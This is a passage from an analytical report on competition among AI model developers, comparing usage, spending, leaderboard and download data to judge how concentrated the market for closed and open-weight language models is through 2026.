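| Similarweb | Website visits, worldwide | Oct 2026 | 57% | 2.5 |
| Similarweb | App users, US | May 2026 | 61% | 2.4 |
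| Graphite | Web visits plus app sessions, worldwide | Jul–Sep 2026 | 81% | 1.5 |

The range arises partly because some measures count people and others count sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and tried Gemini once last month is one user of each in Pew's survey, but contributes hundreds of sessions to ChatGPT and one to Gemini. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) finds that ChatGPT's app has the highest proportion of monthly users who return on a given day, so ChatGPT's share should be larger when measured by sessions than by people.

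App sessions also exaggerate frequent use compared with web visits. A web visit ends after half an hour of inactivity, while an app session is a period of active use. Five quick looks at an app within half an hour could therefore count as five sessions, but five looks at a browser tab in that time would count as one visit.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, since Comscore counts prompts and still finds a fairly even spread. Graphite's figures for Gemini also look too low. If Gemini had about 5% of 76 billion monthly sessions, and 2.6 billion of those were on its website, its app had only a little over a billion. The same subtraction gives Claude's app about 4 billion. Yet Similarweb reports that Gemini's app has many times more monthly users than Claude's, and that Claude's users are only slightly more likely to return on a given day. The session count probably misses much of Gemini's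 use on Android phones, where people can reach it without opening the app. If so, 81% overstates ChatGPT's share, though it's hard to say by how much.

Graphite couldn't check the app estimates independently, but it did check Similarweb's web data by comparing estimated search visits to eight websites with Google's records for those sites. The median correlation worldwide was 0.83, with individual sites ranging from 0.47 to 0.99. This gives some support for the direction of the trends but not for their size, because estimates that were always twice the true number would correlate just as well. Graphite sells marketing services related to search and AI, and discloses that it benefits if people believe both are large and growing.

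Small changes in measurement can look like changes in the market. Microsoft began moving Copilot to a new web address in September 2026. Traffic to the old address halved in October, but Copilot's total traffic was flat. Data from Statcounter, another web analytics company, show ChatGPT's share falling from 80.48% in September to 51.58% in October, while its share of visits in Similarweb's data fell by less than a percentage point. Momentic's explanation is that Statcounter appears to measure how often assistants send people to other websites, which would favour assistants that give many links.

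Nearly all of these sources show that ChatGPT lost a substantial share of consumer use between 2025 and the middle of 2026. Their estimates of its remaining share range from half the market to four-fifths. Averaging the estimates won't resolve this difference, because they measure different things, each of which can reasonably be called "use".

### What businesses spend

Consumer figures are a poor guide to revenue because much of it comes from business contracts and API fees. The most widely quoted estimates for businesses come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys companies about the models they buy. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture capital firm, also surveyed companies and estimated OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%.

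These shares can't both describe the same market, but the two firms may have measured different ones. Menlo's estimates cover models that companies use through APIs. A company that buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its whole staff, while its programmers build software on Claude's API, might spend most of its API budget with Anthropic but most of its total AI budget with OpenAI. The firms' samples could also affect the results. A16z's respondents work at very large companies, some of which probably signed with OpenAI or Microsoft when there were few alternatives. A sample with more young software companies would give more weight to what programmers currently prefer.

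Use and spending can also differ because prices do. In Momentic's list for October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for both input and output. A company that used both models equally, with the same amount of input and output text for each, would send two-thirds of its spending on them to Anthropic. If the company replaced Sol with OpenAI's most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's share would be 29%. A survey of which models companies use could show a tie in both cases.

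Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranks the company it backs first. This could happen without either firm making anything up, because an investor's contacts may include more customers of the companies it backs, and a firm that could defend several measures has a reason to publicise the one that favours its investment. Until someone without a stake publishes audited spending data, it seems safer to say that OpenAI and Anthropic are both large business suppliers than to say which is larger.

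If Menlo's estimates are right, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among businesses, but the HHI would hardly show the change. OpenAI and Anthropic together contributed 50² + 12² = 2,644 points to the index in 2023 and 27² + 40² = 2,329 in 2025.

### Developers' traffic

OpenRouter gives developers a single API for hundreds of models from different companies. Unusually, it publishes traffic figures for competing lineages side by side. These figures come from actual requests, so they don't depend on people's memory or panel estimates.

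But OpenRouter's figures cover only the requests that pass through it. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google or through a cloud provider, and anyone running a downloaded model on their own hardware. OpenRouter's customers are also self-selected. Developers who pay for a service that makes switching easy probably switch more than others and care more about price. Cursor's traffic figures have a similar weakness.

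The published figures rely on metadata, such as which model handled a request and how much text went in and out. They are good for detecting when developers move to a new model but less good for measuring how much anyone values it, because an automated agent that rereads the same long files at every step can produce far more traffic than a person asking one important question. Promotions also distort the figures. When an AI developer offers a new model free for a few weeks, the model's traffic and market share can jump and then collapse once the offer ends, for reasons that have little to do with quality.

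So OpenRouter is better suited to showing how quickly price-sensitive developers respond to a release than to measuring the size of each lineage. It is also likely to make the market look less concentrated than it is, since a customer who wants only one supplier has little need for a router. (Open-weight models' share of its traffic is a subject for a later section.)

### A concentration index without sales data

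The Similarweb series above begins only in 2025, but *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) appears to give an HHI for the whole market in paid access to language models since 2023. In its figures, the HHI falls from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's share falls from 65% to 34%.

Du acknowledges that he had to estimate the market shares from a proxy because he lacked sales volumes, but he doesn't say what the proxy was. He lists three sources of data, none of which includes sales volumes: OpenRouter's prices for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models and how their developers trained them, and 62 model prices, from GPT-3 onwards, that he compiled by hand.

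Du's figures may be based on rough estimates in whole percentages. Du says that the four largest suppliers had about 95% of the market in early 2023. If OpenAI had 65% and the others had 12%, 10%, 8% and 5%, the top four would have exactly 95% and the HHI would be exactly 4,558. Other combinations would also work, so this isn't proof. Such shares would also be odd for early 2023, because it isn't obvious who would have had the other 35% when GPT-4 and Claude had only just appeared and DeepSeek's first models were still months away.

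Du describes the market of early 2026 as "moderately concentrated", using an HHI band of 1,500 to 2,500 from older American merger guidelines. Under the 2023 guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so Du's figure of 2,086 would still put it in the top category. The web-visit HHI of 3,970 is more than twice that threshold.

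Even if Du's index were accurate, it wouldn't establish his conclusion that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to hurry.

### Two routes away from monopoly

When a market starts close to monopoly, its HHI can hardly do anything but fall at first. If a rival gradually replaces the incumbent completely, the HHI drops from 10,000 to 5,000 as the rival approaches half of the market, then climbs back to 10,000 as it takes the rest. Up to the midpoint, the HHI follows the same path as it would if the two were heading for a permanent, equal split.

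In the spring of 2026, the first route looked plausible. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Gemini's visits rose from 19% of ChatGPT's to 50%, a relative advantage of about 1.9 per year, as defined in the previous section. At that rate, Gemini would have caught up with ChatGPT in late August. Instead, its visits fell to 44% of ChatGPT's by October, a relative disadvantage of about 0.3 per year. The HHI has risen slightly since April, mainly because ChatGPT recovered, so there is no sign yet of Gemini taking over.

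This counts against the view that one challenger is steadily replacing ChatGPT, but it isn't good evidence of stable coexistence. Random drift among nearly equal competitors would also produce an advantage that lasts half a year and then reverses. And ChatGPT's recovery began when it still had 53.7% of visits, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would recover from a small share.

Growth from a small share is more informative. Claude went from 1.4% of visits to 11.7%, and it added the most visits in March and October 2026. Its growth advantage over ChatGPT fell from about 3.1 per year in the six months to April to about 0.6 in the next six months. A lineage could slow down like this because it is filling a secure niche, or while it is still becoming dominant, since early growth from a tiny base is rarely sustainable. Claude's trend is also less clear in other data. Digiday reports that its desktop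 conversations in Comscore's panel fell from nearly 40 million in April to 22.3 million in June, while Similarweb shows its web visits rising.

Grok's share of visits rose from 1.0% in February 2025 to 3.5% in January 2026, then fell to 1.9% by October 2026, which looks more like drift than a return to a usual level. DeepSeek's share has been steadier since its launch spike faded, staying between 3.2% and 4.3% every month from August 2025 to October 2026 while Gemini and Claude grew severalfold. More than half of DeepSeek's visits come from China and Russia, where American suppliers restrict access to their products. DeepSeek may therefore have a geographic niche, but it would last only while those restrictions remain and Chinese rivals such as Doubao don't displace it.

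## Does rapid turnover at the top of the leaderboards mean that lineages replace one another?

Since February 2024, the top-scoring AI model has typically held its place for about seven weeks, but the leading lineage has changed far less often. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, half of the new leaders came from the developer that was already ahead, and OpenAI led on 86% of days between March 2023 and June 2026. Most of the turnover came from developers replacing their own models, or from a rival taking the lead for a few weeks and then losing it.

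### How the rankings work

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing models. A benchmark that was hard for GPT-4 may be so easy for later models that they all score close to 100%, which makes it less useful for comparing them. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses results from models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. A model earns a higher score by doing well on harder benchmarks.

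Epoch AI also converts index scores back into expected benchmark results, using S-shaped curves of this general form:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's index score, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply results rise with capability. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with an index score of 150 should get 50% right, a model at 160 should get 88%, and a model at 170 should get 98%. Models above 170 would all score nearly the same on this benchmark, so their ranking would depend on a smaller number of harder tests.

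The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes all the other scores. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. There is little sign that this helped Google's models, which have led the index for only 45 days.

Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by human preference. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two models, and votes for the better one before learning the models' names. Arena then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the chance that a voter prefers the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

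A 10-point lead on Arena means winning 51.4% of votes, and it would take about 4,600 direct votes between two models to distinguish that from a tie with 95% confidence. Arena has also let developers test unreleased models under code names, which rewards trying many versions. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will be rated about 8 points too high on average. New votes after release should remove this error, but by then the developer may already have announced that it is in first place.

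### Many leading models, three leading developers

GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus beat it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

Epoch AI's table of scores can be used to count leads by developer, although Epoch AI doesn't do this itself. Grouping the highest-scoring model on each day by developer gives nine periods, each with a single developer in the lead.

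| Start of lead | Developer | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | OpenAI | 352 | GPT-4 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Anthropic | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| 9 Apr 2024 | OpenAI | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Anthropic | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Google | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
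| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | 201, up to 30 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

This recount finds 16 new leaders after GPT-4, one fewer than Epoch AI does. The difference may come from 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both beat the previous record. The recount includes only the better of the two, GPT-5.3 Codex.

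Eight of the 16 new leaders replaced another developer's model, and the other eight replaced a model from the same developer. OpenAI led on 1,035 of 1,204 days, Anthropic on 124 and Google on 45. GPT-4's long early lead only partly explains OpenAI's share, since OpenAI still led on 80% of the days counted from when Claude 3 Opus took the lead.

OpenAI and Google both regained the lead after losing it, which would not happen under serial replacement, one of the four hypotheses set out earlier. A rival took the lead from OpenAI four times, and each time OpenAI took it back. Google regained the lead in November 2025, seven months after losing it, even though its best model had been more than four points behind in the meantime.

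The record looks more like dominance by OpenAI, but ChatGPT's share of website visits fell by about ten percentage points between January and April 2026, even though OpenAI led the index on every day in between. Most visitors probably never used the "Pro" versions that held several of the records, and some of the leads were too small to notice.

### How much depends on the rules

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. At the end of June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 161.29 (uncertainty range 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5's was 161.00 (158.2 to 169.2). The gap of 0.29 is too small to show which model is better, though the overlapping ranges don't prove that the two are equally good, since some errors affect both scores in the same way.

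ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores can shift between editions because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and benchmarks. If we count Fable 5 as the leader from its release on 9 June, there are 17 new leaders and nine changes of developer, but OpenAI's share of days in the lead to the end of June falls only to 84%. Even if OpenAI had not led on any day between 9 June and 1 December 2026, it would still have led on 75% of days since March 2023.

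Two other rule changes have larger effects. The first leaves out OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer than the standard versions. The second requires a new leader to beat the old one by at least two points.

| Rule | New leaders | Changes of developer | Developers ever ahead | OpenAI's share of days | Ahead on 30 Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 16 | 8 | 3 | 86% | OpenAI |
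| Highest score, without Pro models | 16 | 11 | 3 | 84% | Anthropic |
| Lead of at least two points | 10 | 4 | 2 | 92% | OpenAI |

Under the two-point rule Anthropic never leads, because Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each beat the previous leader by only about one point. Anthropic was still competitive at times, but a strict threshold favours whoever is already ahead, which in this record was usually OpenAI.

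Missing data may also have lengthened GPT-4's 352 days in the lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, but that version has no index score. The April 2024 version scored 1.75 points higher than GPT-4, so the November version might have ended GPT-4's lead several months earlier, though OpenAI would still have been ahead.

All these leads are retrospective, because the index scores old models partly on tests that didn't exist when the models came out. For example, the index ranks o1-mini first for 96 days in late 2024, but OpenAI sold it as the smaller version of o1, and few customers at the time would have called it the best model.

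Other rankings sometimes have a different leader. Arena's voters put an experimental Gemini model first in August 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the Epoch index. In February 2025 they put Grok 3 first, although it is nearly four points behind o1 on the Epoch index. By Arena's measure, at least four developers have led. A model can win votes because its answers are pleasant to read, which most benchmarks don't measure.

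Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models' quality, speed and price, runs another composite index and a separate index of coding agents. On 9 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on both. Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so Fable 5.1 had been six points ahead of Sol. Astra did the general tasks at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost, so the two models differed more in price than in quality.

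The rankings differ most on which developer is first on a given day, the result developers most like to advertise. They show much more consistently that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed at or near the top.

### Why leads are short

Leads would be short even if developers stayed equally good. Since September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose three equally good developers all improve at that rate, and each releases a model every six months, with their releases two months apart. Each new model would be about 2.3 points better than the previous release, which came from a competitor. The newest model would therefore always be the best, and the lead would change hands every two months.

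If that were the full explanation, each developer would lead about a third of the time and set about a third of the records. But OpenAI set 12 of the 16 records after GPT-4. If each record were equally likely to come from any of the three, the chance of a particular developer setting 12 or more would be less than one in a thousand. OpenAI's models may have been somewhat better on average, but OpenAI also had more chances to set records because it released new versions often and sold Pro versions alongside the standard ones.

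OpenAI led from April to November 2025 with four successive models, so the top model changed three times under the same developer. For a customer who used whatever model OpenAI recommended, these changes were upgrades.

### Who has joined and who has left

A small group of leaders could be stable because its lineages are hard to displace, or because nobody else can afford to try. The history of new companies entering the market helps somewhat to distinguish these two explanations.

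xAI is the clearest case of a new closed lineage reaching the front. Founded in 2023, it released its first Grok model that year. Grok 4, in July 2025, scored 147.10 on the Epoch index, less than one point behind o3-pro, which was then the leader. So a newcomer could draw almost level with the leaders in about two years, at least if Elon Musk was raising the money.

Grok didn't stay level with the leader. Grok 4.20 was about a point and a half behind in February 2026, and a test version of Grok 4.3 was nine points behind in April. The lineage continued after xAI's merger with SpaceX.

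Other newcomers gave up earlier. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Amazon did much the same in June 2024 with Adept, a start-up that was building AI agents. Both start-ups avoided bankruptcy and continued to exist, so a list of corporate failures would not include them, but they stopped competing to build the best general-purpose model.

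Money and computing power were not always enough to produce a leading model. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud providers, released its closed Nova models in December 2024. Nova Pro scored 123.73 on the Epoch index, about 13 points behind the leader and below the original GPT-4.

Meta did better when it switched from Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, which scored 154.57 in April 2026, a little over three points behind the leader. Muse Spark is a new lineage in the sense that customers can't download it as they could Llama, but Meta had been training large models for years.

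The table shows the best closed model from each of six developers at the end of June 2026.

| Developer | Best closed model | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
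| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Feb 2026 | 154.3 | 148.8–161.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were about six points ahead of everyone else, and the next four developers were within two points of one another. Timing explains part of the six-point gap, since Google's and xAI's best models were already four months old. Five of these six developers are American, and Epoch AI finds that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States.

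### Could another closed lineage enter?

Training a leading model has become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, about 24 times as many as GPT-4. That would cost roughly $700 million on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and rented for $2 per chip per hour. This covers one training run and excludes experiments, failed attempts, staff, data and the cost of serving customers.

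Coming close to the leaders costs far less. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.38 on the index in January 2026, slightly more than Grok 4 had six months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used only about an eighty-sixth as much computation as Grok 4 required. On the same assumptions, its training run would have cost about $8 million. A follower can copy published methods and learn from other developers' mistakes, and the index may not measure everything the larger training run achieved. Still, the difference is so large that the cost of a final training run can't be keeping every newcomer out.

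Earning the money back may be harder. Kimi K2.5 was about six points behind the leader when it came out, and anyone could download it. A new closed model of the same quality would have to compete with a free one. To charge high prices, its developer would probably need a model close to the very top, and training runs at that level cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta and xAI could spend that much before they had many paying customers.

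Former OpenAI leaders founded Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, and each company raised about $2 billion in 2025. Neither had a model in Epoch AI's table at the end of June 2026. They may need more time, since Grok took about two years to get near the top. If neither ever gets there, a famous founder and $2 billion are no longer enough to enter.

On this evidence, a very rich company or government could still create a new closed lineage if it were willing to accept years of losses. An ordinary start-up seems unlikely to succeed unless it finds a much cheaper way to train models or a specialty that the leaders neglect. The current group therefore looks stable, but partly because it has few challengers. Competition among the incumbents could still eliminate one of them, and a new lineage might not replace it.

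### The developers that leaderboards leave out

People usually judge how many lineages have survived by looking at those that still compete, which makes survival look more common than it is. This is survivorship bias. The table of closed models above has this bias because it includes only developers that were still training models in 2026. The claim that nearly every lineage since 2023 has survived has the same weakness, because it refers to lineages that are well known today.

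A fairer test starts with the developers of 2023 and follows them forward. Epoch AI's table, which keeps old models, has scores for models that 16 developers released in 2023. Only six of those developers also have a scored model from the first half of 2026. The other ten include Stability AI, Salesforce and MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023. Some of the ten, such as Mistral, are still active, so a missing score doesn't prove that a lineage has ended. The survival rate is therefore higher than six in sixteen, but still far below "nearly every lineage".

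All ten published their models' weights, so they should be considered with the other open-weight families. The same test shows no losses among closed developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the only closed developers with scored models from 2023, were all still near the top in 2026.

But the closed developers that dropped out never had an index score. The table lists Inflection's first model without one and doesn't list Adept at all. Including those two changes the number of closed developers that lasted from three of three to three of five. That isn't a reliable survival rate either, since other closed projects probably ended before they had a model to test.

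## How have the open-weight families fared?

Three open-weight families have in turn been the usual starting point for people who adapt models: Mistral in late 2023, Llama in 2024, and Qwen since about the start of 2025. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen. By contrast, the use of large open models, which most people access through a hosting company, has become less concentrated. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, DeepSeek had about three-quarters of open-model traffic in June 2025 but less than a third by January 2026. Open models as a group then gained substantial share from closed ones, a few months after OpenRouter's researchers described the split between the two as an equilibrium.

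### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Most open-weight developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts the files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. People who upload an adapted model can label it with the model it came from, and the report used those labels to count new derivatives each month. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model to another file format.

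| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 | Cumulative downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (Dec 2023) | 4% at most | 124 million (Jan 2026) |
| Llama | 44% (Aug 2024) | 11% | 476 million (Mar 2026) |
| Qwen | 69% (Feb 2026) | 69% | 942 million (Mar 2026) |

Mistral's 4% is a ceiling because it covers every European developer in the count.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular 3.1 versions in July, and Llama's share of new derivatives peaked the next month. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September. Qwen's share had risen from 1% in January 2024, and it kept rising through two more generations of models. The figures also show Qwen in first place as early as June 2024, but Lambert and Brand attribute most of that month's jump to spam. Cumulative downloads changed more slowly because they include the years when Llama was ahead. Qwen's total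 passed Llama's in September 2025, at about 325 million each, and was nearly twice as large six months later.

Of the four hypotheses, this looks most like serial replacement. Each new leader rose from a small share, and neither Mistral nor Llama has regained the lead. But there have been only two replacements, and Llama's share stopped falling. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma each held a fairly steady 10% or so of new derivatives, even though Meta released few models in that time. A displaced leader that settles at a low share could have a niche, or its users could be slow to switch.

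Qwen also ranks first in Hugging Face's own count for August 2026, which Constellation Research quotes. It has 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama, and gained 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year. Google is second with 82,506. Its position is much stronger than in Lambert and Brand's data, probably partly because they leave out older Google models for classifying and indexing text.

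### What a download counts

A download on Hugging Face is a request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a fresh copy every time it starts can add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model. A hosting company that fetches the files once and serves a million customers may add just one. Both effects make small models look more popular than large ones, because programmers prefer small models for automatic tests.

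vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a tiny old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of how automatic downloads inflate the download totals of models from before 2023.

The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is little known outside the field. It converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a computer can search them by meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 7 million a day, but only 5,156 likes, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's August report. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026.

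The same report found that 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories (the folders in which people publish models) account for 99.2% of downloads. This doesn't show a near-monopoly, because 1.5% of 2.96 million repositories is about 44,000, and a hundred equally popular families could produce the same figure. The other 98.5% are mostly experiments and abandoned projects, and 85.6% of all repositories have had fewer than 200 downloads ever. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* gives a better idea of concentration among models that people do download. In its July 2026 snapshot of the 3,000 most popular models, the top ten had 24.8% of downloads and the top 500 had 79.1%.

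Longpre and colleagues tried to remove the automatic downloads. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted each user at most once a day for each model. They also counted only downloads of models less than a year old, reasoning that people who choose a model deliberately tend to choose a recent one.

With these corrections, DeepSeek is ahead of Qwen, with 9.6% of downloads to Qwen's 4.6% among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, whereas Lambert and Brand have Qwen far ahead. Limiting users to one download a day probably lowers Qwen's share more, since its small models are the kind that automatic systems download repeatedly. Another 16.4% of downloads came from an account where users of LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer, republish other developers' models in a convenient format. Some of those downloads must have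 been of Qwen models, but a count by publisher credits them to LM Studio.

The age limit excludes old models even if people still like them. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore repeats the analysis with no age limit and with a limit of six months. Both times, concentration falls for several years and then rises again from 2025, as in the main results. Without a limit, old text-indexing models dominate the rankings.

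Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from the later data, so some of the growth in their totals since then may come from automatic traffic. This affects all the families, though not necessarily equally.

Alibaba's own download figure for Qwen needs the most caution. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far in 2026. The Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face, while the 3 billion seems to come from Alibaba. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, or about 0.9 billion over six months at that rate. Alibaba may have included other websites or more kinds of model, so Qwen's real lead over Meta is probably much smaller than the 13 to 1 these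 figures imply.

Derivative models are better evidence of deliberate choice than downloads are, because somebody usually has to pick a base model, train it and upload the result. Qwen therefore seems to be the most popular base model even if its download totals are inflated.

### Why one layer converged and the other spread out

Qwen's lead is mostly in small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. The table shows the most downloaded model in each size class by 23 May 2026, and how many of the top ten were Qwen's. The names and totals come from Lambert and Brand.

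| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 207 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152 million | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 4 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 22 million | 3 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 1 |

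These are lifetime totals, which favour older models such as Llama 3.1. Even so, four families share the seven first places, and Qwen is weakest among the largest models, where DeepSeek has 47% of downloads.

Most people use the largest models through a hosting company, so OpenRouter's records are a better guide to their use than download counts. However, OpenRouter's customers switch between models more readily than most users do. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

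Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's figures for the ten busiest open models each month. DeepSeek's share of those models' tokens reached 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% a month later. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers all of OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025. It reports that two DeepSeek models once handled more than half of all open-model tokens, until Qwen, MiniMax, Moonshot's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss all gained share within months. By late 2025, no single open model had more than about 25% of open-model tokens.

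That last figure is for individual models, so a developer with several popular ones could have a larger share. Aubakirova and colleagues also give token totals for the ten largest developers of open models over the year from November 2024. DeepSeek had 43% of the combined total, Qwen 17%, Llama 12% and Mistral 9%. These shares give an HHI of about 2,370, or an effective number of 4.2. For new derivatives in February 2026, Qwen's 69% and Llama's 11% alone put the HHI above 4,880, so the effective number was at most about 2.

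The comparison is imperfect because a full-year total combines periods with different leaders, which makes the market look more evenly divided than it was at any one time. In June 2025, DeepSeek's share alone would have put the effective number for hosted traffic below 1.8. Hosted traffic was therefore still the more concentrated of the two layers in mid-2025, and the speed at which that concentration disappeared has since set it apart.

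A likely reason is that users have to redo much of their work when they change models. Someone who adapts a small model chooses a base, prepares training data in the format that base uses, and tests the result. The result is often an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the base it was made for, so changing the base means training again. Qwen also comes in a wide range of sizes under a permissive licence, so a developer who outgrows a 2-billion-parameter model can move to an 8-billion-parameter one without learning how a different family works. Each published derivative also gives other developers another example to copy.

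A customer of a hosted model can often switch to another by changing the model's name in a line of code. The hosting company owns the hardware, and the customer has trained nothing. When a better or cheaper large model appears, customers can move to it within days and leave it just as quickly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

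Self-reinforcement among small models can't be strong enough to lock in a head start, though. Mistral had 57% of new derivatives and lost nearly all of that share, and Llama then lost most of its own lead. An existing adapter ties its owner to the old base model, but someone starting a new project has no adapter yet, and most of the popular software works with every family. Qwen's lead would probably shrink within a year or two if Alibaba stopped releasing good small models.

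Large models gain and lose popularity quickly even in the download figures. To compare models of different ages and sizes, Lambert and Brand calculate a relative adoption metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

A model's score is its total downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest total at the same age among leading models in its size class. A score above 1 means the model is on course for the top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.64 after a week to 9.55 after 90 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.16 to 0.78 over the same interval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored 20 after six months, the best result of any large model examined, which shows that an American newcomer could do well in a market that Chinese developers dominated.

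DeepSeek as a whole led downloads of the largest models, but DeepSeek-V3.2, released shortly before DeepSeek's 31.1% month on OpenRouter, never scored above 1. MiMo-V2-Flash surged on OpenRouter without a similar rise in downloads, so anyone judging large models by downloads alone would have missed it.

Share prices give some indication of which families compete most directly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares prices just before and after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored close to the best closed models. Shares in Zhipu, which makes the GLM family of open models, fell 35%, and MiniMax fell 17%. Contracts tracking the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Investors seem to have expected Kimi to take customers mainly from other Chinese developers of open models,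 which would be consistent with large open models being closer substitutes for one another than for closed ones. Taboga warns that other news was moving prices on the same days, and the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may not mean much.

### Did Llama survive?

In January 2025, Llama had 37.4% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten busiest open models. By August its share was zero because no Llama model was in the top ten, although some people may still have been using Llama. Over the year to November 2025, Llama still ranked third among open families in Aubakirova and colleagues' totals, with nearly 4 trillion tokens, but much of that traffic probably came early in the year.

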